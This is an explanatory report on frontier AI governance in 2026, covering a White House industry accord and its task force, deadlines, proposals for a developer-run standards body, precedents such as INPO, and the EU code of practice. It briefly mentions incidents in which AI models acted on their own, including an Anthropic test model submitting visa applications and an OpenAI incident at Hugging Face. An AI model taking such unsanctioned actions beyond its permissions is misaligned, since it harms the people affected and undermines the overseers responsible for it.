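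The accord also contains only part of what Amodei had asked for seventeen days earlier. It provides for outside evaluators and regular meetings about standards, but does not promise the evaluators the same access as employees or limit the pace of development. That is unsurprising given Zuckerberg's role in drafting it. *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) noted that he had distanced Meta from the calls for a slowdown. Earlier on the same day, Trump had promised that the government would not limit AI development.

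### The task force

Trump said after the lunch that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". The body he set up is called the Super Intelligence Force, in line with an order he signed that day telling federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". It adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day window, ending in mid-February 2027, for working out how the government should handle the technology. Gold (2026) first reported the charter in *White House's AI task force gets to work*.

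Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is a vice chair, as are Scott Kupor and Andrew Ferguson. With Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, Clayton also runs a working group on the accord. Michael's job is to build a system through which developers give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems. The President's science advisers are to write a report on three areas of risk:

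- cybersecurity and critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses
- "model control and accountability"

The task force's leaders warned developers that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". Its first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The reporting system could fill a gap, since the public learned of Anthropic's earlier incidents only because the company went looking for them. But the meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, so the system would rely on companies to report their own failures. A company that expects to be punished for an embarrassing incident, but not for keeping quiet about it, has a reason not to look hard for such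 incidents.

### The deadlines of 3 December

The accord had no dates when the companies signed it. On 3 December they agreed some with the task force, and the White House published them that evening. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each of the six companies has promised:

| Deadline | Promise | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | How large the team is and what it can stop |
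| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | When the auditor finishes and who sees the results |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | How soon the controls must be ready |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | How strict the standards are |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for an independent committee of the board to meet and check compliance | What happens if no meeting takes place |

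Having a deadline is an improvement on the 2023 pledges, most of which had none. On New Year's Day a journalist can ask each company to name its auditor, and any company without one will have missed its target. The roadmap should be the easiest promise to check, because the companies have said they will announce it.

Oddly, the companies will hire auditors a month before they have to settle the standards the auditors might check them against. An auditor could use the time to study the company and comment on its drafts, but may end up confirming only that the company meets weak standards. Four weeks is also a short time to find and hire a suitable outsider. Anthropic might be able to count its embedded evaluators, since the accord accepts an evaluator as well as an auditor. A company with no evaluators in place may hire whoever is available.

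The auditors have no deadline, so even a thorough audit could come too late to be useful. A company could keep its promise by hiring an auditor on 31 December, then release several new models before receiving a report. The board committee might then have little independent evidence to review at its January meeting. In any case, the companies have promised only to aim for that meeting.

### What a breach would cost

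Trump called the accord "morally binding", and The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* reports that he also called it "almost like a constitution". The accord gives no court or official the power to enforce it. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that still described it as "nonbinding" after the December meeting.

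Gold and Talcott (2026) reported in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* that Speaker Johnson mentioned "consequences" for companies that fall short. But the accord contains no penalties. Trump listed the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse of AI. Duball noted that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency that can act against companies that deceive the public.

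The task force can follow up on the deadlines and criticise a company that misses them. The government can also put informal pressure on developers, which want federal contracts and support for their data centres. That pressure might work well on a company that is out of favour, but it is a poor basis for a common framework because it depends on how much the president cares about a particular breach and on his relations with the company responsible.

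Private lawsuits may cost developers more than a breach of the accord would. OpenAI faces a class action in California over the Hugging Face incident. The plaintiffs argue that the company cannot use the fact that its models acted on their own as an excuse. Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in the prospectus for its share sale. But these claims rest on existing law and concern harm that has already happened, so they would not help to make a company hire its auditor on time.

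### Supporters and critics

The administration argues that it can get more from developers by working with them than by regulating them. Vice President JD Vance stressed this preference on the day of the accord, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Trump added that frontier models are so complex that it is very hard for an outsider "to come out and get into these models". He describes the difficulty fairly, but it is also a reason to give outsiders more access, and the accord itself relies on external auditors being able to examine the models.

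The better argument for the accord is its speed. Zuckerberg's idea became a signed document within about a week, while Trump opposed federal legislation and Congress was at an impasse. Zuckerberg called it "a start and an accord that the whole industry could come to". Huang argued that innovation and safety did not conflict. Amodei signed but was more guarded, and told reporters that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". His call for a statute in November suggests he did not think the accord had settled the matter.

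In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord was meant to balance regulation with the freedom that innovation needs, including innovation in safety.

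His colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing", and warned that incidents like the summer's would have greater consequences as models improved. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change to the race between developers would reduce the risks. The accord does not appear to change that race, since a company can carry out all four commitments and still develop its models as fast as it likes.

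The August framework had drawn a different mix of critics. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, said the framework was "not a handshake deal with tech companies" and that the public needed to see it. Representative Lori Trahan did not want oversight "buried inside the national security apparatus". The task force has since moved further in the direction she opposed, with an intelligence chief in charge and a defence official building the reporting system.

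Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also attacked the secrecy, but he feared too much government control. He called the scheme a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's approach. The June order forbids officials to use its review provisions to create a compulsory licence, so he is wrong if he means a legal requirement. His worry makes more sense as a prediction about practice, because a company may have little real choice about taking part if important customers insist on a government review or if officials decide informally who becomes a trusted partner.

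Publishing the August framework would partly answer both objections. Thierer could see whether officials had left themselves room to favour particular companies, and Americans for Responsible Innovation could see what the companies had agreed to. Publication would not reconcile the two sides, because those who want enforceable rules would still find a framework that companies could ignore too weak, and adding penalties would bring it closer to the licensing that Thierer fears.

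## The plan for a standards body run by developers

The six companies that signed the White House accord promised to meet regularly and develop standards, but the accord does not create an organisation to write them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already planning one. They had begun discussing it before Amodei called for coordination on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. The idea grew out of proposals that the three companies and their leaders published in June and July 2026. Governments would have no role in the planned body, although all of those proposals gave them one.

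### The plans of Amodei, Altman and Hassabis

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration must certify before they carry passengers. He wants outside evaluators to test the most capable models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. If a model did badly, the government could block or reverse its release.

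Altman called for a US-led international forum in a Financial Times article on 1 July. It would set standards, assess risks and give countries and companies that followed the rules access to the technology. He wrote that it could "serve as a governance mechanism over the labs", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). A month before the article, his company, OpenAI, had published a more detailed plan for the United States, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The plan would legally require developers to submit their most capable models to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) before release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not stop a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

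In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Its reviews of models would start up to 30 days before release. They would be voluntary at first, then become compulsory for the US market once the tests had proved reliable. Hassabis also suggested that the body could coordinate a slowdown if the danger became serious enough.

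| Plan | Who sets the standards | Who tests | Who can block a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and Anthropic | Developers write their own frameworks to a legal minimum; a government agency oversees the evaluators | The developer and an outside evaluator, perhaps later a government agency | A government agency, possibly only through a court |
| Altman and OpenAI | CAISI in the US and a forum internationally | CAISI, plus outside assessors that it certifies | Nobody; the developer decides and publishes its response to the findings |
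| Hassabis | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | The body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Nobody at first; later, the body's tests would decide |

Larkfield, the invented developer that wanted to raise its danger threshold from five networks to eight, would fare differently under each plan. Hassabis's body would set the benchmark, so Larkfield would gain nothing by rewriting its framework. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI might advise Larkfield to wait, but Larkfield could release the model anyway if it published the advice and its answer. Anthropic's plan would let Larkfield keep writing its own threshold, but an outside evaluator could find that the model posed a significant risk of catastrophe, which would give the agency grounds to act.

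Amodei's plan resembles the FAA less closely than Axios's description suggests. Axios described it as giving a federal agency the power to block a model "from Day 1", but the framework that Anthropic (2026) published alongside the essay is more cautious. It offers legislators a range of options and says they could begin with a lighter one. Under one option, the agency could act only on a specific violation, such as a missing report or a damning outside evaluation, and not on its own assessment of a model's risk. Under another, it would have to sue, whereas the FAA can keep an uncertified aircraft on the ground without a lawsuit. Still, OpenAI's plan has no blocking power at all, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes the two companies' answers as sharply different.

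Like the August framework, Hassabis's plan ties the review to a model's release, so it would miss models that a company uses only internally. OpenAI wants outsiders to assess powerful internal models periodically, and Anthropic wants developers' risk reports to cover any internal models that are substantially riskier than the models they sell.

The companies also disagree about which developers to cover. Anthropic would cover only those that pass a computing power threshold and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), which proposed a body much like Hassabis's a few weeks before he did, has no financial test. It would start with models trained using 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and move to a measure of what models can do. Google's rules would therefore cover a small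 company with a very capable model, while Anthropic's would not.

In its early years, Google's version would be milder than Hassabis's. Auditors would check only whether a company had followed its own framework. The company could respond to the findings before the auditors finished their report, which would then go confidentially to the standards body.

### How federal oversight dropped out

In July the idea of a supervised body seemed to be gaining support. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis’ FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a version overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and that the White House chief of staff was reviewing it. Hassabis said in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that he wanted the body working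 "before year-end".

Officials drafted an executive order, but it failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). A Chinese-language account, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), adds that Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang had publicly opposed the order. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before the government got further involved. Within days of that report, Zuckerberg and Huang were working on the accord.

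OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027, and had tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

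This is hard to reconcile with what Altman wrote in July, quoted by Reece (2026), that "citizens and their elected representatives must make the rules". But he could fairly answer that he had asked them to. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), he recalled expecting Congress to set up a basic framework after he first testified there in 2023, which it had not done three years later.

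### What the Standards Authority would do

According to 李, the working group has four main tasks in mind for the authority. It would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, spell out how companies should carry out their existing voluntary commitments, and certify auditors.

The third task may be the most useful, because many existing promises are vague. A common definition of "before release", for example, might have settled the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro. The authority's definitions could help even if it had no power to punish, because journalists and legislators could use them to identify breaches.

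Much else is undecided:

- **Testing.** Some members of the working group want the authority to add its own tests to CAISI's, because they doubt that CAISI has the resources for increasingly complex models. The group has not settled how the two would divide the work.
- **Membership.** The authority would set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. Meta and many open-source developers are not expected to be in the first round, but could come under the standards later if their models become capable enough.
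- **Enforcement.** Nobody has set out what the authority could do to a company that ignored it.
- **Leadership.** Names under discussion include Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump. The working group had not yet approached everyone on its list.

Two possible scientific advisers show how small the pool of experts is. Beth Barnes founded METR, which reviews developers' risk reports. Paul Christiano sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises CAISI. Both know the subject extremely well, but the authority would need clear conflict-of-interest rules to certify auditors and judge OpenAI's models.

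The accord has complicated the plan. All three companies signed it, so they have agreed to develop standards with Meta, Nvidia and xAI as well. They have also promised to hire external auditors by 31 December, probably before the authority could certify any. If the authority later sets a demanding standard for auditors, the companies may have to replace the ones they hired. To avoid that, they may be tempted to set a standard that those auditors already meet.

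### The existing Frontier Model Forum

The industry already has a body that works on safety standards. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to promote the "safe and responsible development" of AI, as Harrison Dupré reported with some sarcasm in *OpenAI and Google Form New Group to Self-Regulate Their AI*. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The forum publishes guidance on subjects such as testing and gives members a channel for sharing information about threats, but it does not license models or fine companies.

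Google's June paper suggested that a regulator could turn the forum's guidelines into rules. That would be a sensible division of labour, since engineers from rival companies can discuss methods more freely when nobody is about to enforce the result. The Standards Authority would enforce the rules and could take a direct part in testing. But someone who had worked with the forum told The Information that a new organisation would not necessarily solve the problem, and that companies and policymakers sometimes create one in response to public worry.

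### What FINRA has that the authority would lack

FINRA is a private non-profit organisation that inspects its members and charges them fees to pay for its work. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to belong, so a firm that FINRA expels has to leave the business. In 2021 FINRA fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million.

The government closely supervises FINRA through the SEC, which must approve FINRA's rules and can add to them or delete them. A broker who disagrees with a punishment can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), the most detailed proposal for applying the model to AI, notes that FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry.

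Companies would not have to join the planned authority, and nobody would supervise it. The authority could write fines into its membership contract, but its most serious penalty would be expulsion, and an expelled company could still sell its models. The companies could give the authority a mostly independent board without government help, but they have not announced one.

A supervisor also keeps an industry body working. Thomas points out that the easiest course for such a body is to write one acceptable set of rules and stop. He would let the supervisor demand a rule on a particular subject by a fixed date, and write the rule itself if the body's response was inadequate. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would face no such deadline under their own plan, only pressure from bad publicity or the prospect of a statute.

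The president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, so Thomas argues that a non-profit board, which the president cannot dismiss, would better protect the rules from political swings. The authority would have this protection, but its founders include three of the companies whose models it would judge, and it has no public body above it to stop them from weakening the rules.

Only Congress could make membership compulsory. In the meantime, Thomas suggests, the government could buy AI only from companies that meet CAISI-approved standards. This would give developers that want federal contracts a strong reason to join, but it would do less to restrain a company that sells mainly to consumers.

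### Responsible Care and the nuclear operators

Other industries have tried self-regulation, both with and without consequences for companies that fall short. The US chemical industry's main trade association launched Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt codes on matters such as pollution and accident prevention. In the early years they assessed their own progress, without outside inspectors, and the association did not expel those that fell short.

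Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme's results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used a federal register of toxic emissions to follow more than 3,000 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted emissions by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Members were dirtier than comparable non-members and improved more slowly after the programme began. King and Lenox concluded that the programme had let poor performers benefit from its good name without doing the work it required.

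Companies choose whether to join, so members might have improved slowly for some other reason. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), using data on 1,867 plants from 1988 to 2001. They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16% relative to similar plants outside the programme. In a companion study, however, they found that membership cut the likelihood of accidents by about two thirds.

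One explanation for the difference is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while pollution harms its neighbours. If so, AI developers might regulate themselves fairly well to prevent theft of their models, which would cost them a lot of money. They would have less reason to pay for expensive precautions against a model helping someone make a biological weapon, since most of the harm would fall on other people.

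The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the favourable precedent for such a body. American nuclear utilities founded it in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and all of them joined. INPO staff and engineers from other utilities inspect each plant about every two years and grade it. Chief executives learn one another's grades at a private meeting, which embarrasses those with the lowest grades. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums.

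US reactors ran at about 56% of capacity in 1980 and 88% in 2000, and had far fewer emergency shutdowns by the end of that period. INPO probably contributed to these improvements, but every operator belonged to it, so researchers have no non-members for comparison. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission was also tightening its own rules during those years.

INPO also needed that regulator. For years, INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania with little effect. In March 1987 the commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then sent the owner's board a severe assessment of the company's management, and the two top executives soon left. Joseph Rees tells the story in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), whose title refers to the plant owners' belief that one more serious accident could end the whole industry.

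| | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Standards Authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who belongs | Every US nuclear utility | Members of the trade association | Undecided, with Meta probably outside at first |
| Who inspects | INPO staff and engineers from other utilities | Each company assesses itself | Outside testers and certified auditors, perhaps the authority too |
| Cost of doing badly | Embarrassment among peers and higher premiums | Very little | Undecided |
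| Public regulator behind it | One that can shut a plant | None supervising the programme | None planned |

The authority looks more like INPO in its approach to inspection, but its penalties and government backing currently look more like Responsible Care's. AI developers share some of the nuclear operators' fear, because a disaster caused by one company's model could bring severe restrictions on all of them. The calls to slow down after the Hugging Face breach suggest they know this.

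Most nuclear utilities also held regional monopolies in the 1980s, so they could show each other how to run a reactor safely without losing customers. AI developers compete for the same customers and researchers, and a thorough inspection could reveal methods worth billions of dollars. The authority would therefore need inspectors who do not work for a rival, whereas INPO could borrow engineers from other utilities. Competition law may also make developers hesitate to agree on limits.

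### Critics and the developers' replies

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to those companies writing them. The Tech Policy Press article *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* makes a related complaint that Google is also helping to define what counts as an AI problem.

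Hassabis anticipates some of this in his essay. He would exempt models below the frontier, which covers most of what start-ups and universities build, and would open the status of "Frontier Lab" to any organisation whose models meet the benchmarks. He also offers open-source developers a place on the board. But he writes that the status would carry "significant prestige", and smaller companies fear that customers will start to treat it as a mark of quality. The plan for the authority is also, so far, less open than the one in his essay. If open-source developers stay outside the first round and come under the rules later, they will have to follow standards they had little part in writing.

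Other critics doubt that any private body is sufficient. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation would not be enough for AI, and Stan lists Nick Clegg, a former senior Meta executive, among the critics of self-policing. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* accepts that private assessors could gradually take over much of the checking if the government approves them and has the authority to step in when they fail. It insists that "no arrangement of private assurers can ever substitute for that authority".

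The developers largely agree with this in their own papers. Google wanted a government agency to have the final veto over its proposed body, and OpenAI wanted Congress to make testing compulsory. They favored an industry body mainly for its speed and skill. Google expects it to pay market salaries and keep up with research, and Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year, which is more than Congress lets civil servants earn.

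Although the SEC supervises FINRA, a 2025 Washington Examiner article attacked it and similar bodies as an "administrative state inside the administrative state", in which private organisations exercise powers that belong to the government. *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), in the same paper, recalls that attack but argues that the model may suit frontier AI, which moves much faster than federal rule-making. This defence is reasonable for a body whose rules an agency can change, but less convincing for the Standards Authority, which would be equally private and would not have to answer to any public agency.

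## The EU code of practice, written by many parties under a statute

The European Union's legislators first set developers' duties in the AI Act of 2024. The European Commission then brought in about a thousand participants to help work out how developers could meet them. No public body would oversee the planned American Standards Authority, whereas the EU's code of practice is backed by a regulator and fines. Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they must comply with the Act either way.

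### What the AI Act requires

The Act has rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. A company that puts such a model on the EU market must keep technical documentation, give businesses that build on the model the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

Companies have further duties for models with "systemic risk". The European AI Office, the Commission's AI department, lists them in its *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024), which invited people to help draft the code. A company must test such a model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, and must assess and reduce the risks it finds. It must also protect the model and the computers it runs on from intruders, and report serious incidents.

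The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the starting threshold that Google proposed for the United States. A company can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if it is just as capable. Open-weight developers are exempt from some of the paperwork only if their models pose no systemic risk. The Act therefore covers the Chinese open-weight models that the White House's August framework appears to leave out, if their developers offer them in the EU.

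### What signing the code changes

The Act's duty to "assess and mitigate" risks does not specify how Larkfield, the invented developer with the threshold of five networks, should run its tests or which safeguards would be good enough. The Act therefore directs the AI Office to arrange a code of practice that supplies this detail, and a company that signs the code can cite it as evidence of compliance.

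According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that does not sign must "demonstrate compliance through other means". In its guidelines of July 2025, the Commission suggests that such a company compare its own measures with those in the code and explain the gaps. It also warns the company to expect more requests for information. Refusing to sign therefore creates more legal work, but it lets the company's engineers use a method that the code's drafters had not considered.

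Signing the code does not give a company immunity. A company gets a legal presumption of compliance only by following a harmonised standard that European standards bodies have written and the AI Office has accepted. Torchio and Goodgeri (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, describe the code as a tool to help companies while those bodies write the standards. If the drafters had failed to produce an adequate code, the Commission could have written common rules itself. Thomas wanted the supervisor of his American standards body to have much the same power.

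A code can also require less than its statute. The Act requires developers to keep information on how much energy their models use, including during development. A member of the European Parliament complained that the code seemed to relax this duty, and the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to explain, according to her office's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. If the complaint is right, a signatory could follow the code without meeting the Act's requirement.

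### Who took part

The AI Office opened the process on 30 July 2024 and gave people until 25 August to apply. It set different conditions for different kinds of participant:

| Participant | Condition for taking part |
|---|---|
| Developers of general-purpose models | Operations in the EU, or genuine steps towards them |
| Businesses that build on the models, and industry associations | The same, plus a legitimate interest in the code |
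| Academics, independent experts and expert organisations | Relevant expertise, with no need for a presence in the EU |
| Civil society groups and copyright holders' organisations | A presence in the EU, a legitimate interest, and evidence that they represent the people affected |

These conditions were stricter for campaign groups than for companies. An American developer could join even if it was only preparing to enter the European market, but an American campaign group needed a European office unless it qualified as an expert organisation.

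Nearly 1,000 people attended the first plenary, held online on 30 September 2024, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). The AI Office had received almost 430 submissions to a written consultation. CADE's *EU GPAI Code of Practice drafting sparks disagreements* noted that the early results showed developers disagreeing with other participants.

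The participants divided into four working groups, and could join as many as they liked:

- transparency and copyright
- identifying and assessing systemic risks
- reducing those risks, including by protecting models from theft
- risk management inside the company, including incident reports

Thirteen independent experts led the groups as chairs and vice-chairs and wrote the text. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, chaired the third group. The AI Office chose the experts from volunteers, did not pay them, and required them to have no financial interest that could affect their impartiality. The other participants commented on the text in meetings or in writing but did not vote. This gave the chairs a lot of influence and probably explains how a process with a thousand participants produced a readable document.

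### Three drafts and a missed deadline

| Text | Published | Comments due | Main development |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 | Sets out the main ideas for all four groups |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | Adds detail and takes more account of a developer's size |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 | Has 18 commitments, 16 of them only for models with systemic risk |
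| Final code | 10 July 2025 | None | Has 12 commitments, ten of them on safety and security |

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gave participants two weeks to respond, and the chairs published the second draft three weeks after that. A large company with a policy department can manage this pace, but it would have been much harder for a charity with one person working on AI, who also had to read the second draft over Christmas.

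The AI Office had planned to present the final version in April 2025, and the Act set a deadline of 2 May. The Commission published the code on 10 July, ten weeks after that deadline and a little over three weeks before the duties took effect. The process took just over eleven months from the invitation to publication. The chairs never put out a fourth draft for general comment, so most participants could not respond to the changes made in the last four months.

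### The argument over discrimination

The first draft named six systemic risks that every signatory with a sufficiently advanced model would have to assess: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation and large-scale discrimination. Large-scale discrimination could occur, for example, if thousands of employers used the same model to screen job applicants and it systematically marked down one ethnic group.

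Discrimination stayed on the compulsory list in the second draft. In the third, the chairs moved it to a list of additional risks that companies could consider.

Both sides could cite the Act. It defines systemic risks as specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. This favoured the developers, who wanted a short list, because a crude model can discriminate as easily as an advanced one. But the same definition mentions harm to fundamental rights, which include equal treatment. Civil society groups protested, as did several members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act. They told the Commission that a code could not narrow a law the legislature had passed.

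The final chapter names four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks in five areas, including fundamental rights, and treat any they find as seriously as the four.

The developers got discrimination removed from the compulsory list, but civil society won back a requirement that companies look for it. This requirement is weaker than the original wording, because the company makes the first judgement about whether a risk is systemic, but stronger than what the third draft offered. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* still lists threats to fundamental rights alongside the four named risks.

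The final chapter also no longer lists automated AI research separately, and instead treats it as a capability that can contribute to other risks. By 2026 Amodei was giving automated AI research as one of his two reasons for slowing down, though in 2024 the change may have looked like a simple reorganization of the list.

People who wanted to check companies from outside also lost the prospect of specific results to compare. The 2024 invitation had promised objectives, measures and, "as appropriate, key performance indicators". The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained no such indicators and said not to expect any in the final version. It had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead. A good report is very useful to a regulator, but without a common measure it is difficult to tell whether one company's tests are stricter than another's.

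### What Larkfield would have to do

If Larkfield signed the code, it could still choose its own threshold, but it would have to send its framework and every update to the AI Office within five business days of adopting them. If it raised the threshold from five networks to eight, it would therefore have to explain the change to a regulator in writing. Larkfield would also have to send the office a report on the new model around the time of release, giving the test results and its reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable.

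Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Each period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. A company that is slow to recognise what has happened, as OpenAI was in the summer of 2026, can therefore report well after the incident and still meet the deadline.

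Most of this material goes only to the AI Office. Signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only as far as necessary to deal with systemic risks. This limit protects trade secrets and keeps dangerous details from attackers, but a civil society group that spent nine months commenting on the code may be unable to tell whether a signatory follows it.

### The complaint about privileged access

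In April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, published an investigation based on interviews and lobbying papers. They found that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" in the drafting and had weakened the rules, as Euronews (2025) reported. They objected mainly to workshops that the chairs held only for model developers, alongside the meetings open to everyone.

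Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and a significant threat to AI innovation in the EU. The US mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission to object to the code. Later, as the chairs were finishing the text, the Commission gave a few leading US companies special access, according to Tech Policy Press's *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*.

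The two groups later complained to the European Ombudsman, claiming that the consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*).

Before the process began, the Commission had explained the workshops by saying that developers were the "main addressees" of the code and would have to carry it out. The AI Office promised to give all participants the minutes. In March 2025 the Commission said the chairs also planned separate discussions with civil society groups and with businesses that build on the models.

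It makes sense to ask engineers privately whether a proposed test would work, since they might not discuss their methods in front of competitors' customers. But the minutes were a weak safeguard, because the workshops followed the Chatham House rule, under which nobody may reveal who said what, and the European Commission described the minutes as "high-level". A charity could learn that somebody had objected to a measure, but not whether it was Google or a small French company, or how the objection had changed the text. The special access at the end is harder to defend, because by then most participants had no new draft to comment on.

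The companies did not get everything they wanted, as Meta's refusal to sign shows.

### Who signed and who refused

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code:

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed all three chapters, after joining the White House pledge of 2023 or the Seoul pledge of 2024 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI |
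| Signed all three chapters, without having joined either pledge | AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow, WRITER |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Publicly refused | Meta |

The safety chapter matters only to the few developers whose models carry systemic risk, and many of the 21 companies make smaller models.

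Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced in July 2025 that Meta would not sign the code, saying it created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. Meta probably objected to more than a few details, since the final code had fewer commitments than the draft it had attacked. xAI said it supported the work on safety but considered other parts harmful to innovation and the copyright rules overreach. It must now show by "alternative adequate means" that it meets the Act's duties on copyright and transparency. Google signed with reservations, warning that the Act and the code could slow the development of AI in Europe.

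Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are not on the list. If they offer models with systemic risk in the EU, they have the same legal duties as Google, but they have not promised to meet those duties in the way the code describes.

Only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed both the EU code and the White House accord in full, and the same three companies are planning the Standards Authority. Microsoft and Amazon signed only the code, while Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but are not on the EU's list of signatories.

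### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not punish anyone for ignoring them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to investigate, order corrections and impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have the model withdrawn. In 2026 the Commission adopted a regulation that sets out how developers must give it access to their models for testing, and how it can appoint independent experts to do the testing.

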